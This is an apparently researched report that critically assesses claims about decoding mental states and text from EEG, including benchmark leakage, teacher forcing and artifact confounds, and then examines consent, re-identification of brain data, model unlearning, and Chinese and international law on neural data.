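Drowsiness is not among the 36 tasks. It is harder to detect than sleep because the changes in the EEG are smaller and the label is less certain. A driver may feel alert while reacting slowly, so a questionnaire and a reaction test can give different labels for the same minute. An alarm for drivers would also need very high accuracy. Suppose a detector is right 90 per cent of the time, whether the driver is drowsy or alert, and drivers are drowsy in one minute out of 100. In 1,000 minutes of driving, it would catch nine of the ten drowsy minutes and raise 99 false alarms, so only one alarm in 12 would be real.

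Imagining a hand movement weakens certain rhythms over the part of the brain that controls the hand, but the strength and position of the change vary from person to person. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Lévy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a public benchmark in which software distinguished four imagined movements with 43.3 per cent accuracy. Real movements are not much easier to distinguish. When 20 people typed on a keyboard, a simple classifier trained separately for each person could tell from the EEG which hand had pressed a key only 64 per cent of the time.

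"Attention" can mean several things. One narrow task is to identify which of two competing voices a listener is following, and Chen and colleagues tested their models on this kind of task, among others. Attention is harder to label in a launch audience, because a person who looks bored may be thinking hard about the last slide. Workload is easier to label because the researcher can set a task's difficulty, but harder tasks may also change how people move and how often they blink.

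Emotion labels are the least certain. Researchers commonly evoke emotions with film clips and label each EEG recording with the emotion the clip was meant to evoke. If all the "amused" recordings come from a few comedies, a model can learn the rhythm of their cuts and soundtracks instead of amusement. A fair test needs both clips and people that were not in the training data.

### How a test can overstate accuracy

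Suppose a volunteer does an easy task for 20 minutes and then a hard one for 20 minutes, and software cuts the recording into 1,200 two-second pieces. Researchers put a random fifth of the pieces into the test set and train a model on the rest. The chance that the pieces just before and after a given test piece are both in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, so 96 per cent of test pieces have at least one neighbour in the training set.

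Neighbouring pieces look alike whatever the volunteer is doing, because the electrodes settle and the skin gets warmer over the session. Suppose a model copies the label of the most similar training piece, and that piece is always a neighbour when one is available. The model would correctly label almost all of the 96 per cent of pieces that have a neighbour in the training set. It would also get half of the remaining 4 per cent right by chance, for a total of about 98 per cent. On a new person it would score 50 per cent, because it has learned nothing about mental effort.

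*Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) compared recordings of people silently repeating sentences. Recordings were most alike when they came from the same person on the same day, less alike when they came from the same person on different days, and least alike when they came from different people. Whether the sentence was the same made only a small difference. These results suggest that a random split lets a model rely on similarities between recordings from the same person, especially on the same day, which have little to do with the sentence.

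Alternating the easy and hard tasks in short blocks would help, as would testing on a different day. Testing on new people is stricter still. Training on the user's own data is legitimate for a product that begins with a calibration session, but the accuracy then applies only to calibrated users, not to new people such as a thousand strangers who put on a headset at a launch.

A similar leak can occur if the foundation model was pretrained on the test recordings. Chen and colleagues excluded such results from their rankings. *NeuralBench* marked them but kept them because its developers saw no clear sign that the overlap raised scores.

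### Brain, eyes and muscles

Even a model that works on new people may be detecting eye movements rather than brain activity. The front of the eye is electrically positive relative to the back, so turning the eyes changes the voltage at nearby electrodes. Listeners may look towards the voice they are following, and a model could then detect their attention from the direction of their gaze.

Blinks can have the same effect. Suppose people blink at random, averaging 8 times a minute while absorbed in a film and 16 while distracted. A program that counts blinks for one minute and labels a person attentive if there are 11 or fewer will be right about 88 per cent of the time, without using any brain activity.

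A program that infers mental states from blinks in an EEG could be useful, but a cheap camera could do the same job. The program would also fail when someone blinked more because of dry air or contact lenses. Muscle activity causes similar confusion, because a program could infer amusement from a smile or effort from a clenched jaw rather than from brain activity. Developers who claim that a system understands mental states "directly from neural signals" need to show that it outperforms one given only the eye and muscle signals.

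### EEG with video

In *EgoBrain*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined EEG with video from a helmet camera. They recorded 40 people for a total of 61 hours as they sat at a table and did 29 everyday activities, such as reading, drawing, solving a puzzle and drinking bitter gourd juice. Each person wore a 32-channel wireless headset with conductive gel. The table gives the percentage of activities that the system classified correctly for people whose data it had not been trained on.

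| Input | New people, familiar surroundings | New people, new surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| EEG alone | 8.44% | 9.36% |
| Video alone | 78.44% | 63.40% |
| Both | 80.16% | 66.70% |

The headline figure of 66.70 per cent comes mostly from the video. Guessing evenly among the 29 activities would be right 3.4 per cent of the time. The puzzle filled 4.29 of the 61 hours, so a system that always answered "puzzle" would be right about 7 per cent of the time if the test recordings had the same mix of activities. EEG alone did only slightly better than that.

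Adding EEG to video appears to raise accuracy by 3.30 points in new surroundings. However, Lin and colleagues found that some components of their network improved the combined system but harmed the video-only one. Without those components, video alone averaged 64.94 per cent, which reduces the gain to 1.76 points. The accuracy of this simpler version also varied considerably between training runs, with a standard deviation of 3.64 points.

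Recognition improved most for one of the three groups of play activities, rising from 46 to 64 per cent. Lin and colleagues suggest that EEG helps with mentally demanding activities. It also helped when the camera had a poor view. Recognition of drinking rose from 74 to 91 per cent in the published chart (the text gives 87 to 94). In one example, the camera couldn't see the cup, and the video system mistook drinking for snacking because of a nearby bag of crisps. The researchers think the EEG helped by picking up mouth movements and preparation for swallowing. If so, some of the improvement may have come from muscles in the face and throat. Adding EEG lowered accuracy from 83 to 77 per cent for writing, which the camera could see well.

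A sensor on the cheek could distinguish between the two explanations. If video plus the cheek sensor worked as well as video plus EEG, the brain signal would add little.

### From brain waves to text

The boldest claims for EEG concern language. In 2022, Wang and Ji used a pretrained language model called BART to turn EEG from people reading sentences into text. In their test, they gave BART the correct earlier words of the sentence each time it predicted the next one. This practice, called teacher forcing, is useful in training but makes a test far too easy, because a language model given "the cat sat on the" can predict "mat" without any EEG. A person who cannot speak also has no way to supply the correct earlier words.

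In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with three language models, training and testing each system once on EEG and, as a control, once on random numbers. The table gives BLEU-1 scores, roughly the percentage of words in the output that also occur in the true sentence.

| Language model | EEG | Random numbers | EEG, correct earlier words supplied | Random numbers, correct earlier words supplied |
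|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 13.69 | 14.22 | 39.31 | 39.69 |
| Pegasus | 8.47 | 9.06 | 38.18 | 39.17 |
| T5 | 16.64 | 15.54 | 43.50 | 43.63 |

Supplying the correct words, a practice called teacher forcing, about tripled the scores or more, while replacing the brain signals with noise made almost no difference. When a participant read that a film was neither particularly good nor monstrous, the system without teacher forcing produced "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946." Many of its other outputs also began with "He was". The text was fluent because the language model BART had already learned English.

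Zhang, Bao and colleagues found the same problem in 2026 when they tested eight models on the reading data that Jo and colleagues had used. The models did no better with EEG than with noise. They then made new 128-channel recordings over eight days while participants read each sentence and silently recalled it word by word. They trained a separate model for each person to match the EEG to a numerical summary of the sentence's meaning. The correlation with the correct summary was 0.09 to 0.17 for EEG and 0.01 to 0.07 for noise.

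This is some evidence that the EEG contained information about the sentences, but the noise control is weak. For all eight models, the noise score is the same on the new data as on the old, to two decimal places, which suggests that nobody ran a separate noise test on the new sentences. A correlation of 0.17 is far too weak to produce readable text.

Other recent work sets a lower goal. *Brain-CLIPLM* (2026) proposes that EEG preserves a few keywords of a sentence's meaning, which a language model can then expand. It found sentence-specific information in the EEG, but only with a fixed vocabulary of keywords and a limited pool of sentences. *EEGHyena2* (November 2026) states that the language model has to supply vocabulary and sentence structure that the EEG cannot.

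*Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain, 2026), the most careful recent test, recorded one volunteer for about 49 hours with 19 dry electrodes. The volunteer read about 240,000 words of Sherlock Holmes stories, one word at a time. The researchers varied the font, size and colour at random so that a word's appearance would reveal less about its identity. Long words stayed on the screen longer, so the researchers also used EEG segments of fixed length to prevent a model from inferring a word's length from the length of its recording.

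The model compared each piece of EEG with 512 word presentations from the same passage and ranked the words. On average, the correct word came in the top ten 6.7 percentage points more often than with shuffled EEG. The gain appeared in all 576 versions of the model trained in the main experiment. The researchers had no separate final test set and used the same score to choose the best point in training, so the figures are probably somewhat high.

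This result shows that EEG can contain information about individual words while someone reads, even when recorded with dry electrodes. Accuracy was still rising as the researchers added data. But removing four electrodes at the back and sides of the head reduced the gain by about a third, so part of it probably came from visual processing. The result is also far from recognising a word on the first attempt, and the words were shown on a screen.

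### Typing and silent speech

Lévy and colleagues tried to decode what people typed from recordings of their brain activity. Participants memorised a short Spanish sentence and typed it without seeing the result. The researchers used either EEG or magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of the brain's currents. The skull distorts these fields much less than the voltages that EEG measures. The system was trained and tested on the same people, 20 with EEG and 20 with MEG. Its character error rate, the number of corrections needed per 100 characters, was 67 per cent with EEG and 32 per cent with MEG. The Next Web (2026) gives slightly lower rates of 65 and 29 per cent.

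In one of the best EEG results, the system decoded "La ciencia de la idea rompe la visión" as "La ciencia de la idea las mas de esos", which is right for the first half and then becomes a string of common words. In the MEG data, the system tended to confuse letters that were close together on the keyboard, so it was mainly detecting finger movements.

Decoding has recently improved much more with MEG than with EEG. In *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) used MEG rather than EEG to record nine people typing for ten hours each, and reached a word error rate of 39 per cent. *Text Without Typing* reports that combining people's data lowered the median word error rate to 47.8 per cent, from 66.5 per cent when training on one person alone. This supports pooling recordings from many people, but each person had supplied ten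 hours of precisely labelled data from a room-sized scanner.

Silent speech is harder to decode because nobody knows exactly when a person thought a particular word. Marquardt and colleagues describe the problem as circular, because building a decoder for spontaneous thoughts requires recordings labelled with those thoughts, and labelling them requires a decoder. Asking people afterwards gives only a rough time, while telling them what to think mixes the brain's response to the instruction into the recording. A thousand hours of EEG from a silent audience would have the same problem.

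Silent speech does leave a trace in the brain that implanted electrodes can pick up. Marquardt and colleagues cite a 2025 study that used such electrodes to decode imagined sentences in real time from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. They also cite a study by Csaky and colleagues that used EEG and MEG to compare silent reading with silent speech for the same five words. Decoding accuracy was 30 to 40 per cent for reading and at chance for silent speech.

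To compare tasks with different numbers of answers, the next table calculates how far each result moved from guessing towards a perfect score:

(accuracy − guessing) / (100 − guessing).

| Target | Accuracy | Guessing | Share of the way to perfect | People | Training data from the test person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand that pressed a key | 64% | 50% | 28% | 20 | yes |
| Four imagined movements | 43.3% | 25% | 24% | – | – |
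| 29 everyday activities | 9.36% | 3.4% | 6% | 40 | no |
| Five words, read silently | 30–40% | 20% | 13–25% | 1 | yes |
| Five words, silent speech | about 20% | 20% | about 0 | 1 | yes |
| 512 speech segments, read aloud | 48.5% | 0.2% | 48% | 1 | yes |

The last row comes from a study in which Sato and colleagues recorded one person reading aloud for 175 hours. When they used only about three hours of data, accuracy fell close to the much lower levels of earlier work. Reading aloud also moves the jaw and tongue, so the result is weak evidence about silent thought.

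### What an audience headset could detect now

An eight-channel headset with good contact could often detect whether someone's eyes were closed and, over several minutes, could probably detect whether that person had fallen asleep. With electrodes at the back of the head, it could also identify which of several flickering parts of a screen a person was looking at. *NeuralBench*'s dataset for a related task, in which lights flash in coded patterns, has only eight channels. But many people would find a flickering screen unpleasant.

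A headset's electrode positions limit what it can do. When Chen and colleagues tested models with fewer channels, they chose electrodes to suit each task, such as those over the movement areas for imagined movement. A commercial headset has to use the same positions for every task, and a band across the forehead would mostly miss both the visual and the movement areas.

Blinks, clenched jaws and head movements would be easy to detect and could indicate how restless an audience was. EEG averaged over many people might also show which parts of a presentation held attention, provided each recording had accurate markers. Judging one person's attention or workload would probably require calibration with that person. There is no good evidence that such a headset could tell what a stranger in the audience was feeling, whether they agreed with the speaker, or what they were thinking.

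NeuroDance could use its ND1000, which records muscle activity alongside EEG, to test whether a model identifies attention from brain activity. It could train one model on all the signals and another on only the eye and muscle signals, then test both on new people on another day. If the first model were clearly better at identifying attention, that would be evidence that it was using brain activity.

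## Consent, privacy and the law on brain data

A search found no published consent terms or ethics approval for the July recording. The announced plans suggest that such terms would have to cover two further uses of the data, since agreeing to wear a headset for an hour does not imply agreeing to either. According to the CCTV text in 第一财经, large-scale collection will keep accumulating data for training neural foundation models, and NeuroDance's NeuroAI platform is meant to let customers reuse pooled recordings.

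### What participants need to know

A consent form should list every signal the device records. Besides EEG, the ND1000 picks up heartbeat and breathing, and a heartbeat recording can reveal an irregular rhythm that the wearer doesn't know about. Participants should know whether anyone will look for signs of illness and tell them about any they find.

Each use of the data needs separate consent. A participant may be happy to have their recording shown as a moving line on a stage display and used in university research, but unwilling to have it used to train a commercial model or shared with the company's customers. A single signature for every use forces that person to agree to all of them or not take part. The consent form should also state who will receive the data, how long it will be stored, how to withdraw, and what the company will delete after a withdrawal.

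The rules of the EEG contest at the 2026 World Robot Conference require signed consent for every session, and a team must delete a participant's data and notify the organisers if that person withdraws. The organisers also plan to release the recordings as an open dataset, but the rules contain no procedure for withdrawing after the release, when other people may already have copies. Each participant's folder is labelled with a code such as S001 instead of a name, but it contains both the EEG and the signed consent file. If the consent file shows a name, anyone who receives the whole folder can tell whose EEG it is.

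Buyers of consumer headsets face similar questions. Genser, Damianos and Yuste (2024), in *Safeguarding Brain Data*, reviewed the policies of 30 neurotechnology companies and found that 29 appeared to have access to their customers' neural data without meaningful limits.

### Why removing names may not anonymise EEG

Software can match an unnamed EEG recording to a named one from the same person if the features that distinguish that person's EEG stay stable. For example, one person's alpha rhythm may peak at 9.5 Hz and another's at 10.5 Hz, and the folds of the cortex and the thickness of the skull affect how strongly each electrode picks up the rhythm. Companies often replace names with codes and call the result anonymous, but this doesn't remove these features from the recording.

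Recordings from the same day share quirks unrelated to identity, so useful tests of identification use recordings from different days. In the 2022 study *Person-identifying brainprints are stably embedded in EEG mindprints*, software trained on one day's recordings did better than chance at picking the right person out of ten from recordings made up to four weeks later, but its accuracy fell as the gap grew.

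Muhaimin and Nagarajan (2026), in *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG*, obtained much higher accuracy with 54 people who imagined moving their hands in two sessions. They gave the software examples labelled by person from the first session and tested it on single trials, each lasting a few seconds, from the second. Their best method identified the right person 90.8 per cent of the time. It used how strongly the signals at different electrodes varied together, which software for decoding imagined movement also uses.

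A model's internal features can also identify people. *When Certificates Fail* (2026) tested a network trained for a task other than identification, and a simple classifier still identified people from its features in a later session. When the researchers shuffled the names as a check, accuracy fell to chance.

The largest of these tests concerned verification, where software decides only whether a recording belongs to the person it supposedly came from. Fallahi, Arias-Cabarcos and Strufe (2025), in *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics*, used the Penn memory study's recordings of 345 people in 6,007 sessions. They trained a network on 230 people and tested it on 100 others. They report the equal error rate, which is the error rate when the system wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person.

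| Study | People in the test | Time between recordings | Result | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Person-identifying brainprints* | 10 at a time | up to four weeks | above chance, falling with time | 10% correct |
| *When Certificates Fail* | 15 | separate sessions | 48% correct | 6.7% correct |
| Muhaimin and Nagarajan | 9 | separate sessions | 90.8% correct | 11.1% correct |
| Muhaimin and Nagarajan | 54 | separate sessions | 90.8% correct | 1.85% correct |
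| Fallahi and colleagues | 100 | one day | 6.7% error | 50% error |
| Fallahi and colleagues | 100 | one year | 14.3% error | 50% error |

An error rate of 6.7 per cent is too high for picking one person out of a large crowd by yes-or-no matching. If software compared a named recording with a thousand unnamed ones, including one from the same person, it would accept about 67 strangers along with the right match. Longer recordings help, and Fallahi and colleagues cut the error by about 40 per cent when they used four seconds of EEG instead of one. An hour-long recording contains far more data, though much of it repeats the same information.

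Using few electrodes gives only limited protection. Fallahi and colleagues reduced the number of channels from 93 to 14, 7 and 4, to imitate consumer headsets, and the matching error rose relatively little. Changing the type of device made a bigger difference. The error was about 12.5 per cent between two similar caps, but 39 to 44 per cent, close to guessing, between one of those and a cap from another maker. Their network was trained on very few people who had worn both, so a better-trained one might do well. A standard headset makes recordings easier to pool, but it probably also makes people easier to match.

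### Finding the name

All these tests gave the software a reference recording from a known person. Without one, an attacker can tell that two files came from the same brain but not whose brain it was. In *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*, Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues (2026) separate the risk of re-identification, meaning that someone recovers the person's name, from the risk of singling a person out from others. Their panel rated the likelihood of each from 1 to 5 for 34 kinds of brain data. Raw EEG scored 2 for re-identification and 3 for singling out, and the panel classed it as "distinctive" rather than "identifiable". The panel classed only raw structural scans of the head, from which software can reconstruct a face, as identifiable.

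The power spectrum of an EEG, which lists the strength of each frequency, scored higher than the raw signal, at 2.5 and 4. Publishing a summary instead of the full recording therefore does not guarantee privacy. The ratings are expert judgements, not measured probabilities, and a discussion group of only four people reviewed the EEG ratings.

Pernet and colleagues consider the risk low in practice because there is no large public database of named EEG recordings. They also cite work on brain scans with the faces removed, in which software found the right person 9.6 per cent of the time among 157 candidates but only 0.03 per cent of the time among 865,000. The rates for EEG may differ, but searching a city's population would be much harder than searching 54 volunteers.

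A headset company could identify a participant from her EEG more easily than a stranger could. If someone from the July event later bought an ND8 and recorded her EEG under her own account, the company would have a recording with her name on it, made with similar equipment, to compare with the thousand or so from the event. Other companies could do the same if they had both sets of data.

Ordinary details can also identify a participant. A colleague who knows that a left-handed woman in her sixties took part in Guangdong may be able to find her recording using only the age, sex, handedness and city attached to each file. Pernet and colleagues excluded such details from their ratings, although researchers usually share them with the recordings. Video might also identify people, because blinks show up clearly in EEG and an accurate time axis shows when each one happened. If a camera filmed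 the audience closely enough to show people's eyes, someone could compare the blinks in the video with those in the recordings, since two people rarely blink at the same 15 moments in a minute. Nobody has reported trying this with the July data.

Software can remove some of the identifying information from EEG. Muhaimin and Nagarajan shifted each person's pattern of variation towards the group average. Among 54 people, the best of five attacks then identified the right person 9.9 per cent of the time, down from 90.8 per cent. That is still about five times as good as guessing, and a different kind of attack might do better. The change also reduced the accuracy of their main decoder for imagined movement by 2.1 percentage points, and that of another decoder by 6.9.

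Anonymisation needs testing against new attacks. In *Bridging Privacy and Utility* (2025), a network trained to recognise people from sleep recordings made at home failed completely on anonymised versions of the recordings. But networks trained afresh on the anonymised data could still recognise people, with accuracy only 21 to 24 per cent lower than on the original recordings.

### Withdrawing from a trained model

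Deleting a person's file is easy if the company knows where the copies are. Removing the file's influence on a model is harder. If a thousand people's alpha rhythms peak at 10.2 Hz on average and a person with a peak at 9.2 Hz withdraws, the new average is

(1,000 × 10.2 − 9.2) / 999 ≈ 10.201 Hz.

Subtracting one person's data from a total works because each person contributes a known amount. A neural network keeps no such total, and training on one person's EEG affects how it learns from everyone else's, so nobody can isolate one person's contribution and subtract it.

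The sure way to remove a person's data from a trained model is to retrain it from scratch without that data. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) notes that people can ask for deletion even if they once agreed to the training. It proposes a method that takes less computation but must be set up in advance. Developers first train a model on a version of the data altered to conceal individual records, then fine-tune it on the originals. When someone withdraws, they return to the model trained on the protected data and repeat only the fine-tuning, without that person's recording.

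Fully retraining an EEG model can be inexpensive. Shahi and colleagues' retraining of REVE took 376 processor-hours, which would cost about 1,100 dollars at an assumed rental price of 3 dollars an hour. A company could collect withdrawal requests and retrain every few months. Customers who had already downloaded the old model or built their own on top of it would be a harder problem.

Quicker methods adjust the trained parameters directly. A good method must keep the model accurate and leave no recoverable trace of the deleted data. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, concludes that researchers still poorly understand how well most methods meet either requirement.

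A participant would also struggle to check whether the company had complied. In *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, Tai (2026) tested three EEG foundation models, including LaBraM. Tai tried to identify which recordings were used to train a classifier built on each model's output, and scored 0.50 to 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Tai didn't reconstruct anyone's raw EEG, which is somewhat reassuring. But the models' outputs revealed the strength of different frequencies in a person's EEG, even when that person was absent from the attacker's training data, and adding noise did not solve the problem.

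### The rules in China

The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, is the main binding rule. It gives extra protection to sensitive personal information, defined as information whose leak or misuse could easily harm a person's dignity, safety or property. Its examples include biometric and health data, and all personal information about children under 14. The law does not mention EEG, but its list of examples is not exhaustive. 陈 (2026) argues in *脑机接口数据使用与保护研究* that data from brain-computer interfaces involve sensitive information, which seems right for raw EEG attached to a name or an account.

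A company that processes sensitive information needs a specific purpose and must show that the processing is necessary. It must explain the effect on the person, obtain consent separately from its general terms, and carry out an impact assessment beforehand. It needs new consent to use the data for a new purpose or to pass them to another company that will decide for itself how to use them. A parent or guardian must consent for a child under 14. Serious violations can bring fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover.

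People can withdraw consent at any time, and the company must then delete their information. If deletion is technically difficult, it must stop all processing except storage and security measures. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. How these rules apply to a trained model is unsettled. A company could argue that the training took place before the withdrawal and that the parameters contain no personal information, while a participant could reply that every further use of the model draws on their recording.

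The law doesn't cover anonymised information, which it defines as information that cannot identify a person and cannot be restored to a form that does. NeuroDance might argue that coded EEG meets this definition. The identification studies weaken that argument for raw EEG, particularly while the company holds a list of participants. The argument would be stronger if the company destroyed the list and no other named recordings were available.

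The Ministry of Science and Technology's ethics guideline of February 2024, *脑机接口研究伦理指引*, is more specific about brain recordings but has less force, as the ministry offers it to researchers and institutions "for reference". Under the guideline, researchers should obtain written consent, ask for it again if a new risk emerges, and let participants leave unconditionally at any stage. An ethics committee should approve the consent form, the range of data collected and the people who may see the data. Researchers should also not exaggerate their results, which is relevant to an announcement that AI can now understand people's mental states directly from neural signals.

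The guideline applies to research, so a company could call its event a product demonstration and argue that it is exempt. State television credited a research team with a world first, which would weaken that argument. Some of the guideline's requirements also repeat binding law, including the rules on personal information, which applies whatever the company calls the event.

The seven ministries' implementation opinions of July 2025 are industrial policy. Tianjin University's *China's First Dedicated Testing Platform for Brain-Computer Interfaces Established in Tianjin* (2025) describes their aim as getting products into healthcare and other fields faster. The opinions guide officials and companies, and a participant could not rely on them to get a recording deleted.

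Several newer documents concern devices. A standard in force since January 2026 defines terms for medical brain-computer interfaces, according to TechNode's *China issues first industry standard for brain-computer interface medical devices* (2025). *National Standards Define Development of Emerging Tech* (Tang, 2026) lists brain-computer interfaces among the subjects of 18 national standards for emerging technologies that the market regulator announced in April 2026. Many Chinese national standards are recommendations that companies have to follow only if a law or contract requires it.

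The medical regulator's guiding principles of June 2026 would probably not cover a headset like those at the launch. As Wang (2026) reports in *NMPA rolls out guiding principles for brain-computer interface devices*, they define a medical brain-computer interface as equipment that decodes neural signals in real time and connects a patient with an external device. A headset that only records a healthy audience does neither. The Personal Information Protection Law would still apply to identifiable recordings, whether or not the device is medical.

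Chinese lawyers disagree about whether existing law is enough. In *神经数据保护的法理阐释与规范构造*, 汪 (2026) identifies three approaches: using existing law, amending it, or creating new rights for neural data. 汪 favours working towards an international convention. A separate statute could settle the legal status of trained models, but regulators could do much of that by explaining how existing law applies to EEG.

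### UNESCO and the American states

UNESCO's General Conference adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology on 12 November 2025. The recommendation covers devices from design to disposal and addresses companies as well as governments, but it is not legally binding, as Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* explains. It also covers consumer headsets. Smedley (2025) reports that it calls for explicit consent, advises against non-therapeutic use by children and young people, and warns against using the technology to monitor workers' productivity.

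Some American states have binding laws that cover neural data, though the details vary. These laws would apply to NeuroDance only if it did business with people in those states.

| State | In force | Would it cover a consumer EEG headset? |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | only if the company uses the data, or intends to, for identifying people |
| California | January 2025 | yes, if the company is large enough; users can limit some uses, but the company need not ask first |
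| Montana | October 2025 | yes, with express consent |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | yes, with consent, for data from the brain and spinal cord |

Colorado's condition leaves a large gap, because a company could measure attention all day without using the EEG to identify anyone. California's law also excludes information inferred from non-neural data, so an attention score from a camera would not count as neural data there, even if it revealed as much as one from a headset. In a 2026 brochure, UNESCO's national commissions raise concerns about other data that companies may use to infer mental states.

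The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Data Protection in the context of neuroscience and neurotechnologies* (2026) would supplement a data-protection treaty. The engineering association IEEE is preparing a voluntary standard for responsible design, partly because consumer headbands are not covered by the rules for medical devices, according to IEEE Brain's *IEEE Advances Responsible Neurotechnology Standard* (2026).

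### Headbands in a primary school

In 2019, pupils at a primary school in Jinhua, in the eastern province of Zhejiang, wore EEG headbands during lessons. BrainCo, a company with roots at Harvard, made the headbands. Each had one electrode on the forehead and two behind the ears, and its software turned the signal into a concentration score. A light on the front showed red when the child was focused and blue when the child was distracted.

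The Wall Street Journal filmed the class for a video about AI in Chinese schools. It reported that the teacher's computer received the scores and that the school sent parents a report with each child's concentration at ten-minute intervals. One boy said his parents punished him for low scores.

The story spread on Chinese social media at the end of October. Critics objected to the surveillance and the pressure on children, and some compared the device to the golden band that tightens around the Monkey King's head in *Journey to the West*. A neuroscientist told the Journal that fidgeting or a badly fitted electrode could affect the signal. A forehead electrode also picks up blinks and frowns, which could lower a child's score.

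BrainCo replied that the headband was for training attention, not for monitoring pupils, and that teachers saw the class average. This conflicts with the Journal's account of individual reports. The local education bureau stopped the school from using the headbands.

A parent's signature would not have made the choice free, because parents depend on the school's goodwill and a child who refuses stands out when everyone else has a light on their forehead. For a free choice, families would need to be able to refuse without the teacher knowing, pupils who refused would need an equally good lesson, and the scores would have to stay out of marks and reports. Even with free consent, the school would need evidence that the scores measured attention.

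An employee asked to wear a headset has similar reasons to agree. The company may promise that refusal has no consequences, but the person asking also decides on promotions. Chinese law lets employers process some personal information without consent if staff management requires it. An employer might argue that this covers a driver's fatigue alarm that works and deletes its data after each shift, but the argument would be hard to defend for monitoring an office worker's concentration. The 2024 ethics guideline calls for strict control of research and applications in education and employment, where people compete with one another.

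If companies or universities supply their own staff or students for any mass recording, the organisers should recruit them through someone with no authority over them and not tell their managers who refused.

### How freely to share

The case for sharing brain data rests largely on cost and reliability. Pernet and colleagues cite an analysis that found 913 publications based on shared data from one international collection of brain scans. Collecting those data anew would have cost an estimated 0.89 to 1.71 billion dollars. Sharing also lets other researchers check results and helps the study of rare diseases, for which any one hospital may have too few patients. In China, *AI大模型与数据集协同驱动脑机接口技术创新及产业发展* (Li and Yao, 2026) lists poor sharing among the obstacles to better models, though Li works for a state-owned data company, which has an interest in more data trading.

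Pernet and colleagues rated types of data and conclude that researchers could share between 38 and 67 per cent of them with minimal restrictions. The lower figure excludes all distinctive data, including EEG. They argue that brain data without faces pose no greater risk, in theory, than the clicks and typing rhythms that companies already use to single people out for advertising. The comparison is fair for the risk of identification, but many people also object to being singled out for advertising.

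Strict limits on purpose have a different justification, which is that a recording may outlast the promises that accompanied it if a company goes bankrupt, changes owners or finds new customers. EEG collected to study audience reactions could later help an insurer look for signs of illness if methods improve. People can't change their brain's resting rhythm the way they can change a stolen password. Fallahi and colleagues point out that a login system could switch to the brain's response to a different stimulus, but this wouldn't protect recordings already in circulation.

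The medical case for sharing brain data is strongest when many independent researchers can use the data and the results become public. It is much weaker when a company keeps recordings on its own platform and sells access. NeuroDance could strengthen its case by letting outside scientists analyze the July data on a secure server without downloading the recordings. It could ban attempts to identify participants, log every analysis and inspect results before they left the server. Participants could then see which studies had used their recordings, and withdrawing would keep their recordings out of future studies.
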